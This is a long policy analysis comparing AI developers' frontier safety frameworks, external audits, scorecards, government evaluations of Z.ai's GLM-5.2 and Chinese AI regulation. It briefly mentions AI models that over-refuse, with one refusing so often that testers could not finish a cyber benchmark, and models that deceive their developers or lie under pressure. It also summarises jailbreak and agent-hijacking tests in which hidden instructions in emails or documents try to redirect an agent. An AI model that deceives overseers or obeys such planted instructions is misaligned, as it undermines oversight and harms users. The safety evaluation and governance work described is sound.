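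Security still matters to these developers when they delay or withhold a release. Theft of GLM-5.3's weights before Z.ai published them would have defeated the purpose of the staged release. If Z.ai's evaluations had found the model too dangerous to publish, the company would have needed to protect the weights for as long as they remained dangerous. DeepSeek could face the same problem with an L3 model that it offers through its own service but is not allowed to publish. Its tiers determine whether it may release the weights, but not how well it must guard them before release or if it never releases them.

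Tampering is another danger and may be worse for open weights than for closed ones. If an intruder secretly altered a model shortly before publication, everyone who downloaded it would get the altered version, and the developer could not replace their copies. Google's security levels cover unauthorised modification as well as theft, and a Chinese developer would have at least as much reason to adopt the provisions on modification.

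Developers that publish their weights may also want to keep their training methods secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to these methods, which are harder to guard than weights because a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. RAND warns that leaks could lower the barriers to dangerous abilities. G42's level 3 is unusual in covering algorithmic secrets as well as weights.

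Two US companies have rules that allow open release, in different ways. Google can decide that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks, in which case the recommended security level no longer applies. This exception covers all its thresholds, including the one for automated AI research, so Google could in principle publish a model for which it would otherwise recommend level 4. Google still separately requires that the remaining risk of an external release be acceptable, which should be hard to achieve for a model whose safeguards anyone can remove. It does not explain how it would weigh the benefits or who would do so.

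Meta bases security on a model's risk level. The version of its framework that METR excerpted keeps High and Critical models within a restricted group of staff and lets security for Moderate models "depend on the release strategy". Meta must therefore reduce a model's risk to Moderate before it can publish the weights. This rule is clearer than Google's, but it depends on safeguards that still work after publication. The Future of Life Institute lists fine-tuning, misuse filtering and geographic restrictions among Meta's examples of mitigations, but fine-tuning and filtering offer little protection once the weights are public. The institute also found that Meta had not updated the documentation of Llama 4 Maverick, one of its open-weight models, to reflect the revised framework, so outsiders could not see how Meta applied the rule to that model.

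Google says it may lower the recommended security level for a model whose abilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. A Chinese developer that publishes a strong model can therefore reduce the protection Google considers necessary for its own models. Google's policy is reasonable if the models are comparable, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a similar one is free to download. It is not reasonable if the closed model is much more capable, and a developer has a financial interest in judging that it is not.

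## External review of models and of compliance

Most of the rules in these frameworks leave the company to judge itself. External review brings in people who have less to lose from an unfavorable finding.

METR found accountability measures in all twelve frameworks it compared in December 2025. But it counted internal boards and published reports as accountability, so the figure doesn't show how many companies let an outsider check their work.

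### Testing, risk review and compliance audit

Outsiders can do three different jobs:

- In pre-release testing, they run their own tests on a model before the public gets it, looking for dangerous abilities or ways round the safeguards.
- In a risk review, they read the developer's assessment and judge whether the evidence supports its conclusions.
- In a compliance audit, they check whether the developer did what its framework required.

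The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body set up by leading AI companies, makes a similar distinction. In "robustness" assessments, assessors apply independent methods, while in "confirmatory" ones they check the developer's work for accuracy, completeness and sound reasoning, sometimes by repeating the tests.

Reviews of models and reviews of compliance can each miss problems that the other would catch. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its page of policy updates still lists the lapses (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer.

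A compliance auditor would certainly have reported Anthropic's late tests, though the delay hardly mattered. A risk reviewer would have worried more about the weak tests, because they can make a dangerous model look safe. A pre-release tester could have run stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the testing deadline to six months. An auditor who checks only compliance would not object to the extension, since the company was then following its new rule.

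### What the frameworks promise

The entries for Google, Meta, Magic and Naver follow METR's December 2025 comparison.

| Developer | Pre-release testing | Risk review | Compliance audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2.2) | Expert input to its assessments | Optional, before final decisions | About once a year |
| Anthropic (3.4) | Outside evaluations as appropriate | Required for some redacted reports; reviewers publish their findings | About once a year |
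| OpenAI | When available and feasible | Optional expert opinions | Its own yearly assessment |
| Google (3.0) | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |
| Meta | None recorded | Outside experts take part where appropriate | None recorded |
| Magic | Outside advisers may help | None recorded | None recorded |
| G42 | General pledge of external red-teaming | None recorded | Once a year |
| Naver | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |

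Anthropic and G42 are the only companies in the table that promise an outside compliance audit. Anthropic retained this commitment when it rewrote its policy in 2026. The audit covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, and neither version of the policy commits Anthropic to publishing the result. The new policy gives an auditor less to check because it replaced several fixed safeguards with duties to publish and explain. An auditor can check whether a Risk Report came out on time, but a risk reviewer has to judge whether it was right.

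Version 3 of Anthropic's framework added a formal risk review. The reviewers receive a nearly unredacted Risk Report and publish their opinion of its reasoning, its conclusions and the company's reasons for redacting parts of the public version. Apart from confidential details, Anthropic lets them publish anything, including complaints about its conduct during the review. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and neither they nor their superiors may be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Since April 2026, the reviewers have also needed approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose Anthropic's board.

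The review is mandatory only if the report covers a model at the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has reached the threshold. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the equivalent threshold in the previous policy, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. Even a heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold would not need outside review unless the trust asked for it.

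Anthropic's staff are a partial check on the redactions, because they can object if the public version leaves out too much. But in July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising the full report to all staff with regular clearance and now promises it to at least 200 employees.

The timing also limits what reviewers can prevent. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to its board and asks for comments within 30 days. If the board received a report on 1 March, the comments might arrive on 7 April, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers the report, and that it may require this later.

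Anthropic has used external reviewers more than its policy requires. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR worked on several reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports over the previous year. These reviews matter because, as GovAI points out, the reports otherwise rely largely on what the company says about itself.

OpenAI's commitments to external review are conditional. Under the Preparedness Framework, it works with outsiders to test a model's dangerous abilities if it thinks the model needs deeper testing and testers are "available and feasible". It may have outsiders try to break its safeguards on similar terms. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts for an opinion. In its legal framework, OpenAI likewise says only that it "may solicit" outside input.

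OpenAI assesses that legal framework at least once a year but names no outside auditor. It does use outside audits and certificates for information security, which has established standards, and could extend the practice to safety if similar standards existed.

METR records only that Google aims to share information with governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Google may also tell other organisations. This helps outsiders respond to a danger that Google has recognised, but does not help them find one that it has missed.

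Much of the hedging goes back to the Seoul commitments, in which companies agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". G42, Naver and Zhipu signed the same text as the US companies. The frameworks are not much stronger on independent checks inside the company. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve developers no credit for internal audit.

### G42's audits and its first transparency report

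When it launched its framework in February 2025, G42 (2025) said it would "engage in annual external reviews to ensure compliance" and publish a transparency report with safety insights and risk assessments. As written, this commitment is about as strong as Anthropic's annual review and stronger than anything OpenAI or Google had promised. Like Anthropic, G42 did not commit to publishing the reviewers' findings.

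G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), published eight months later, describes committees, checklists, risk assessments for new projects and staff training, which 92% of full-time employees had completed. It contains very little information about how dangerous G42's models are and no test results for the biological or cyber abilities of particular models, although the February announcement had suggested that it would include risk assessments.

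The external audits were still a plan. According to the report, G42 "will conduct annual external governance audits", and outside auditing is among 23 listed initiatives, some of which had yet to begin. The report names no auditor. The framework was only eight months old, so the first annual audit was not overdue. It would have been due around February 2026, and a similar report written after that date should either describe an audit or explain its absence.

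G42 calls its Responsible AI Review Committee an "independent evaluation body", but the committee is part of G42. It can stop a project that poses unacceptable risks. G42 also launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, a public platform that scores models on cyber, chemical and biological risks. Inception, a G42 company, built the platform. Inception's chief executive, Andrew Jackson, was also G42's chief responsible AI officer and led the board overseeing the framework. The platform is still useful because outsiders can compare its scores with their own results.

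METR and SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which is different from checking whether G42 follows it. Their help probably explains why G42 has an audit clause when several larger companies don't. If either group later audited G42, it would be judging the company against rules the group had helped draft. That would be a mild conflict of interest in a compliance audit, but a more serious one if the auditor also had to assess the rules themselves.

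### Naver and the Chinese developers

Naver's risk review is entirely internal. Its Future AI Center discusses risks, a working group chooses which to raise, and the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. A risk that the working group leaves out may never reach the board. An outside reviewer would be most useful when the working group makes its choice, but METR records no role for one.

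The Shanghai framework binds no company, so a recommendation in it on outside review would not commit any developer. The laboratory behind it has tested other developers' models, but only ones that were already public, so it could not delay a release or examine a developer's internal safeguards.

Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 came closer to pre-release testing, because outside partners examined the model before its weights were public. DeepSeek relies on its own ethics committee, whose members may know the models well but work for the same company as the people who want to release them.

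### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company host a team of outside evaluators with access similar to employees'. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this, and OpenAI promised a similar step.

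Anthropic began giving outside evaluators employee-level access in October, starting with six METR employees. They received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, and the company may ask them to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

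METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level see less but, like METR, may publish without permission. Groups at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish.

An embedded team with access to internal reports could learn of an incident like the July attack on Hugging Face within days and ask whether the company had followed its own rules. A pre-release tester who receives a finished model would learn nothing about it.

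The arrangement has serious limits. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's rules for risk reviewers would exclude a housemate or partner, but not a friend who works in the same building.

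Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, which address part of the criticism. METR can now publish without Anthropic's permission, even if the findings embarrass the company, but it still can't make Anthropic change anything. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for a regulator that can impose consequences. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no clause on embedded evaluators, so the company could end the arrangement without violating the policy, though it would have to explain why.

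In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He compares this to security audits of large organisations, where two auditors find real problems in the areas they reach and nobody looks at the rest. This seems right. METR's team can show that a problem exists, but if it reports none in some part of Anthropic, that will be weak evidence that the part is safe.

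Other US companies have made a looser promise. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI pledged in a White House accord in September to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This went beyond the outside scrutiny that METR had recorded in Google's framework. The accord widened the gap in promises between US developers and the rest, while the gap on pausing was shrinking.

### Who could do the reviewing

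The companies' clauses show that evaluators are scarce in the US too. OpenAI makes outside testing conditional on finding good testers. Anthropic calls its risk reviews an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for them. METR helped write G42's framework, reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports and now has six people inside Anthropic. If OpenAI and the other signatories of the accord all want embedded teams, they will compete for a small number of qualified people.

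Anthropic is trying to enlarge the pool of reviewers. It is working with the consultancy Accenture, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* also names the AI company Faculty and Hugging Face among its contacts. Large consultancies have the staff that METR lacks, but they probably know less about how models can mislead their testers, knowledge that Anthropic's policy singles out as essential for reviewers.

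Abu Dhabi has fewer obvious candidates for external reviewers. G42 founded the Responsible AI Future Foundation there with Microsoft and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and designed it to be independent of its founders. The foundation does research, and G42 does not present it as an auditor of G42's models, a role in which it would struggle to look impartial. G42's other evaluation projects, including benchmarks for medical and Arabic-language models, come from its own group of companies.

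In China, by contrast, the Shanghai laboratory has the skill to test models from many developers, and Concordia AI can judge a risk assessment. But no company has promised to give them access before a release and publish their findings. A Chinese developer could make that promise without waiting for new institutions, so a shortage of evaluators is not a good reason to leave it out.

Almost no company besides Anthropic and G42, American or otherwise, has promised external compliance audits. Anthropic has had outsiders examine its risk assessments and now its daily work, while G42 had not reported any external audit by October 2025. A shortage of available auditors may partly explain this, but METR and SaferAI were willing to help G42 with its framework from abroad, and a compliance audit would require only somewhat more access than drafting the framework did.

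Embedding evaluators across borders would be much harder than drafting a policy, which requires few secrets. An employee-like role gives outsiders access to training methods and security arrangements that governments also care about. Anthropic's policy allows the company to withhold information to comply with export controls and national security restrictions. A Chinese company that invited six METR employees into its offices would probably face objections from both the US and Chinese governments, so it would need domestic evaluators whom foreigners also trusted.

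## Scorecards, company surveys and tests of released models

Outsiders without access to a company can still score its published policies to see how much it has promised, and test its released models to see what they can do and which requests they refuse. Comparing the scores with the test results helps show whether developers whose policies are missing safety provisions also release riskier models.

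### Three sets of scores

METR recorded which of nine common elements each of the twelve published frameworks contained in December 2025. For SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the same companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in July 2026, four of which had no framework. METR did not total its table, so the counts below come from adding up its lists.

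| Developer | Elements present, of nine | Score on 65 criteria | Safety-framework grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | C |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | C- |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | Not graded |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | Not graded |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% | Not graded |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | Not graded |
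| Naver | 5 | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | Not graded |
| Z.ai | No framework | No framework | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | No framework | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | No framework | F |
| Mistral | No framework | No framework | F |

No non-Western developer has a score in all three columns. METR and SaferAI covered only companies with frameworks, so they rated G42 and Naver but none of the Chinese companies. The institute rated three Chinese companies but not G42 or Naver. A single ranking of US and non-Western developers would have to combine scales that measure different things.

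### What the counts leave out

METR's nine elements are capability thresholds, weight security, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, testing that draws out a model's full abilities, a schedule for evaluations, accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy. G42 has all nine, and four of the nine US developers have fewer.

All twelve frameworks include deployment safeguards, accountability and an update procedure, so they differ only in the other six elements. G42 has all six, xAI has three, and Naver and NVIDIA have two each. Naver has a condition for withholding a model and a schedule for evaluations, while NVIDIA has weight security and a condition for halting development.

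The table records whether an element is present, not how strong it is. Anthropic and Microsoft both have nine elements, but Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34% and Microsoft 18%. Anthropic and Cohere both have the accountability element, but they scored 49% and 7% on governance in the SaferAI study. G42's count of nine therefore shows only that its framework covers the usual subjects.

### Scores for firmness and detail

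Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving 10% for a bare mention, 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a moderately detailed one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency across companies.

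The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers the dangers a developer looks for. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how it decides when a risk is too great. Risk treatment covers its safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

| Dimension | Median of the twelve | G42 | Naver | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 17% | 7% | OpenAI, 32% |
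| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 18% | 7% | OpenAI, 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 24% | 8% | Anthropic, 41% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 38% | 18% | Anthropic, 49% |

G42 came third overall, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, because of its high governance score. It was close to the median on the other three dimensions, and if ranked by their average alone, it would fall to fifth, also behind Google DeepMind and Meta. Naver scored poorly on everything except governance, where it was ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI.

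METR and SaferAI both rated G42 well, but they had also helped to write its framework. Even without bias, a framework written with a scorer's advice will probably contain what the scorer looks for. Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check G42's.

All the companies score low. The median for the nine US developers is 18%, which is below G42's score and above Naver's. Anthropic and Magic, both American, are 23 percentage points apart, a much larger gap than the one between G42 and a typical US developer. Stelling and colleagues estimated what the industry could already manage by combining the best score any company had earned on each criterion, which gave a total of 54%.

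None of the twelve companies scored above 10% on having a process for finding unknown kinds of risk, and none reached 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on explaining why they had left a risk out. G42 therefore documents its omissions better than most US developers, whose readers usually cannot tell whether the company considered a missing risk and rejected it.

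The study gave its top score to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. Because it scores only documents, it also cannot show whether companies keep their promises or whether their safeguards work. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a published summary of a model's tests and safeguards, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. An earlier draft of that framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks. The final version, published the month after Grok 4's release, left out the thresholds.

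### Grades for companies with no framework

The Future of Life Institute used 37 indicators in six domains, including safety frameworks, risk assessment and current harms. It collected evidence until 3 June 2026, and a panel of seven researchers and governance experts then graded each company in each domain. The reviewers chose their own weights. The institute averaged their grades without publishing the individual ones, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

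Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no safety framework but received a D- in that category, only one step below xAI, which has a framework and received a D. The institute says the two Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment, not their own leadership on safety. In the previous edition, from December 2025, reviewers also commended practices that Chinese rules require, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. But regulation cannot fully explain the D-, because DeepSeek works under the same rules and received an F. DeepSeek's grade predates the policy it published in December 2026.

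The evidence included the companies' answers to a 34-question survey on whistleblowing (16 questions), safety practices and teams (9), outside testing before release (6) and internal use (3). Five of the nine companies replied. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

The four companies that did not reply also have the four lowest overall scores. Not replying may have lowered their scores, because taking part in the survey is one of the indicators and reviewers have less to credit when a company doesn't answer. Careless companies may also be less willing to answer questions about safety. The grades don't show how much each effect matters, but Z.ai, which replied, scored 0.88 overall and Alibaba, which didn't, scored 0.87, so replying did not help Z.ai much.

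Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk. That may influence its choice of indicators, though the grades do not follow a simple regional pattern. The three companies with a failing overall grade are xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (French).

The ratings differ more in the middle of the table than at the top. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework gave more detail on threat scenarios and monitoring after release and used less discretionary wording. The institute, which also considers research, testing and disclosure, put Google well ahead. A difference of a few points between two developers is therefore weak evidence, and a comparison between G42 and Meta needs the same caution.

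### What GLM-5.2 can do

GLM-5.2 is a good test case because Z.ai released its weights on 16 June 2026 without having published the framework it promised at Seoul. The most detailed account is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models.

The evaluators downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own servers. They reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks, which suggests that they had set the model up properly. For the capability tests, they used versions of the leading US models without their usual filters, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

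CAISI combined the benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On the resulting scale, a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the lower-scoring model has an even chance, the higher-scoring one would succeed about 91% of the time.

On this scale, GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. Its cyber ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. CAISI concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Some of the individual results, as percentages, were:

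| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on a browser component) | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | About 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

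The gap is small on the science questions, which are public and which all the models answer well, but large on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. A public benchmark can overstate the ability of a model that saw the questions during training, or it can be too easy to separate strong models. Either way, Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding looks too generous, since CAISI placed the model significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

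ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the patch that fixes it and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each of 16 stages it reaches, from triggering a crash to running the attacker's own code. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available credit.

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reached a similar judgement in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It placed GLM-5.2's cyber ability in the range of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found the model less reliable. In a set of long attack scenarios, GLM-5.2 often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but solved none of the scenarios.

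Other Chinese models also struggled with the hardest tasks. In July, the US and UK government institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 failed to run an attacker's code on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20.

### What GLM-5.2 refuses

CAISI tested safeguards using the public versions of the US models, with their filters on. It sent each model 30 openly malicious requests for help with attacks, then repeated them using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so even a successful one might not have helped the attacker much.

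But when nobody stated a malicious purpose, GLM-5.2 never refused to build the attack on ten ExploitBench tasks. This suggests that Z.ai trained the model more to recognise bad intentions than to limit a dangerous skill. Refusing every such task would hinder defenders, who also write attacks to test their own systems, but criminals can easily leave out their purpose.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures only how readily the models help, and their advice might not work.

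The model did better against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar event or document that an AI agent reads. CAISI tried 31 public attacks and chose the best one for each situation, but never managed to hijack GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to design new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than the other open-weight models in the test, but not as long as the closed US models.

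SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which cites TechCrunch. SaferAI found the model a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biological tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

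SaferAI's finding of no refusals looks more severe than CAISI's, but the two probably set different kinds of task. CAISI's openly malicious requests gave the model an obvious reason to refuse, which SaferAI's may not have. The two findings agree on exploit development, where CAISI also left out any malicious purpose.

CAISI's tests probably understate how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, because they used only prompts, and anyone with the weights can remove the model's refusals. But CAISI did not test the model through Z.ai's service, which may have extra protections, so its results apply less to Z.ai's ordinary customers than to people who download the model.

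Z.ai planned a staged release of GLM-5.3, with the weights delayed by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques usually got round the released model's safeguards, though it was written for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

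### Concordia AI's monitoring

Tests of one model can't show whether safeguards are improving across the industry. Concordia AI runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform that tests models from many developers repeatedly. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* gives some of the results, in which a higher score is safer:

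- On one measure of safeguards, 40% of models scored above 80 and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 in all the tests.
- On MASK, the test of lying under pressure, only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. If the score is the share of honest answers, that 30% would fail even xAI's lenient limit.

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Similarly, Stelling and colleagues found that measures against loss of control were among the least developed parts of the frameworks. Developers have spent years learning to make models refuse dangerous requests but have fewer proven ways to stop a model from deceiving them. The stagnation concerns the models as a group, so it is poor evidence for a weakness specific to Chinese developers.

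In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of its platform about three weeks earlier, so part of the rise could come from a change in method. The rise is therefore not a reliable measure of how much more dangerous models became that summer.

### What a missing framework predicts about a model

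Z.ai has no framework, even though its GLM-5.2 was only months behind the leading US models, whose developers already had frameworks when their models were at that level. Z.ai therefore can't argue that its models are too weak to need one, although that argument may still hold for other companies.

Having no framework predicts weaker safeguards somewhat better. GLM-5.2 helped with attacks and biology questions that US models declined. But CAISI compared it mainly with closed US models, which run behind filters that published weights lack. A fairer comparison would use an open-weight model from a US developer that has a framework. Without that comparison, the results don't show how much of the difference comes from having no framework and how much comes from publishing the weights.

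The differences among companies without frameworks are also large. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models. In the institute's category for current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C-, while Meta received a D- and xAI an F despite having frameworks. That category also covers matters such as privacy and military use, so it doesn't measure only how models behave. But in the Shanghai laboratory's malicious-code test, xAI's Grok 4 also did worse than Z.ai's GLM-4.7 after a safety reminder.

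A missing framework is a better guide to what a company might do with a dangerous model. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 and then delayed those of GLM-5.3, and no published threshold would have let an outsider predict either decision. G42's framework would have required stronger safeguards if the company had built a model that reached its cyber threshold. G42 could still have judged that the model fell below the threshold, or broken its own rule, but outsiders could have held it to a written standard.

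## Whether state rules supply the missing provisions

Z.ai had no framework when it published GLM-5.2, but it still had to obey Chinese law on generative AI. If that law already required what US companies promise in their frameworks, Z.ai would gain little by repeating it in its own policy. A state rule can explain a missing provision in this way only if it binds the developer, covers severe risks, and requires roughly what the provision would. Several Chinese rules meet one of these conditions, but hardly any meet all three.

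### Chinese rules and guidance

| Instrument | Binding? | Whom it covers | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Yes | Providers of public services in mainland China | Hardly; mostly content and users' rights |
| Basic security requirements, April 2025 | Recommended standard, used for registration | The same providers | No |
| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Yes | Universities, research institutes and companies | Possibly, in reviews of high-risk projects |
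| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | General duties | Agent developers | Loss of control in operation |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | No | Developers and regulators in general | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Emergency response guidelines, September 2025 | No | Generative AI providers | Briefly |
| Industry safety commitments, December 2024 | No | 17 signatories | General testing; no red lines |

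The Interim Measures have the most force. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI, issued them in 2023. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025), providers whose services could sway public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. To pass, they must show that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect individuals' rights, among other things.

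Article 14 of the measures comes closest to a withdrawal clause. A provider that discovers unlawful content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. This duty would probably apply if a chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent. But it applies only after the model has produced something unlawful, and a company could arguably comply by blocking the answer without removing the ability from the model. A capability threshold applies as soon as tests reveal the ability, even if no one has misused it.

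TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, set out the assessment in the standard GB/T 45654-2025. The standard is formally recommended, but regulators use it to decide who may launch. A provider first submits documents on its training data, data labelling and plan for monitoring the service. The model must then pass tests for 31 risks covering content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. An early draft from February 2024 also told providers to pay attention to long-term risks such as self-replication, malware and biological or chemical weapons. Regulators have therefore considered adding severe risks to the assessment, but the 31 tested risks do not include them.

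The ethics measures apply earlier in development. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they proceed. Certain high-risk projects also need a review by outside experts. The draft required committees only "where conditions permit", a phrase the ten issuing bodies deleted. China's general science-ethics rules of 2023 already required expert review of highly autonomous decision systems in settings that threaten safety or health, so the measures could cover some severe risks. However, they do not specify what level of AI capability should lead a committee to stop a project.

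DeepSeek's ethics committee, which must approve its L2 and L3 releases, may be the one these measures require. If so, the company decided what the committee should check, but the committee exists because of the law. The law would then be a cause of DeepSeek's framework, which is the opposite of what regulatory substitution predicts.

The policy on AI agents names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, it requires developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour. A requirement to "improve" gives a regulator little to enforce. A stricter rule may follow. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reported in July that China had approved a project to write a mandatory national standard for agents. Depending on its final text, the standard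 could be the first Chinese rule that both binds developers and directly addresses loss of control.

### Framework 2.0 and the industry's promises

Framework 2.0 covers severe risks best, and it binds nobody. TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre published it in September 2025 with help from laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in it and describe several countermeasures:

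- Developers should keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of their training data.
- They should build "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations.
- They should assess more carefully how flaws spread from open-source models into products built on them.
- Regulators should grade AI systems by how intelligent they are, what they do and how widely people use them.

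A circuit breaker resembles a pause commitment, but the framework does not specify what test result should trigger it. A company could follow the advice by building a circuit breaker without ever deciding when to use it. The countermeasure for open-source models is even less detailed, and Sheehan and Singer call it unsatisfying.

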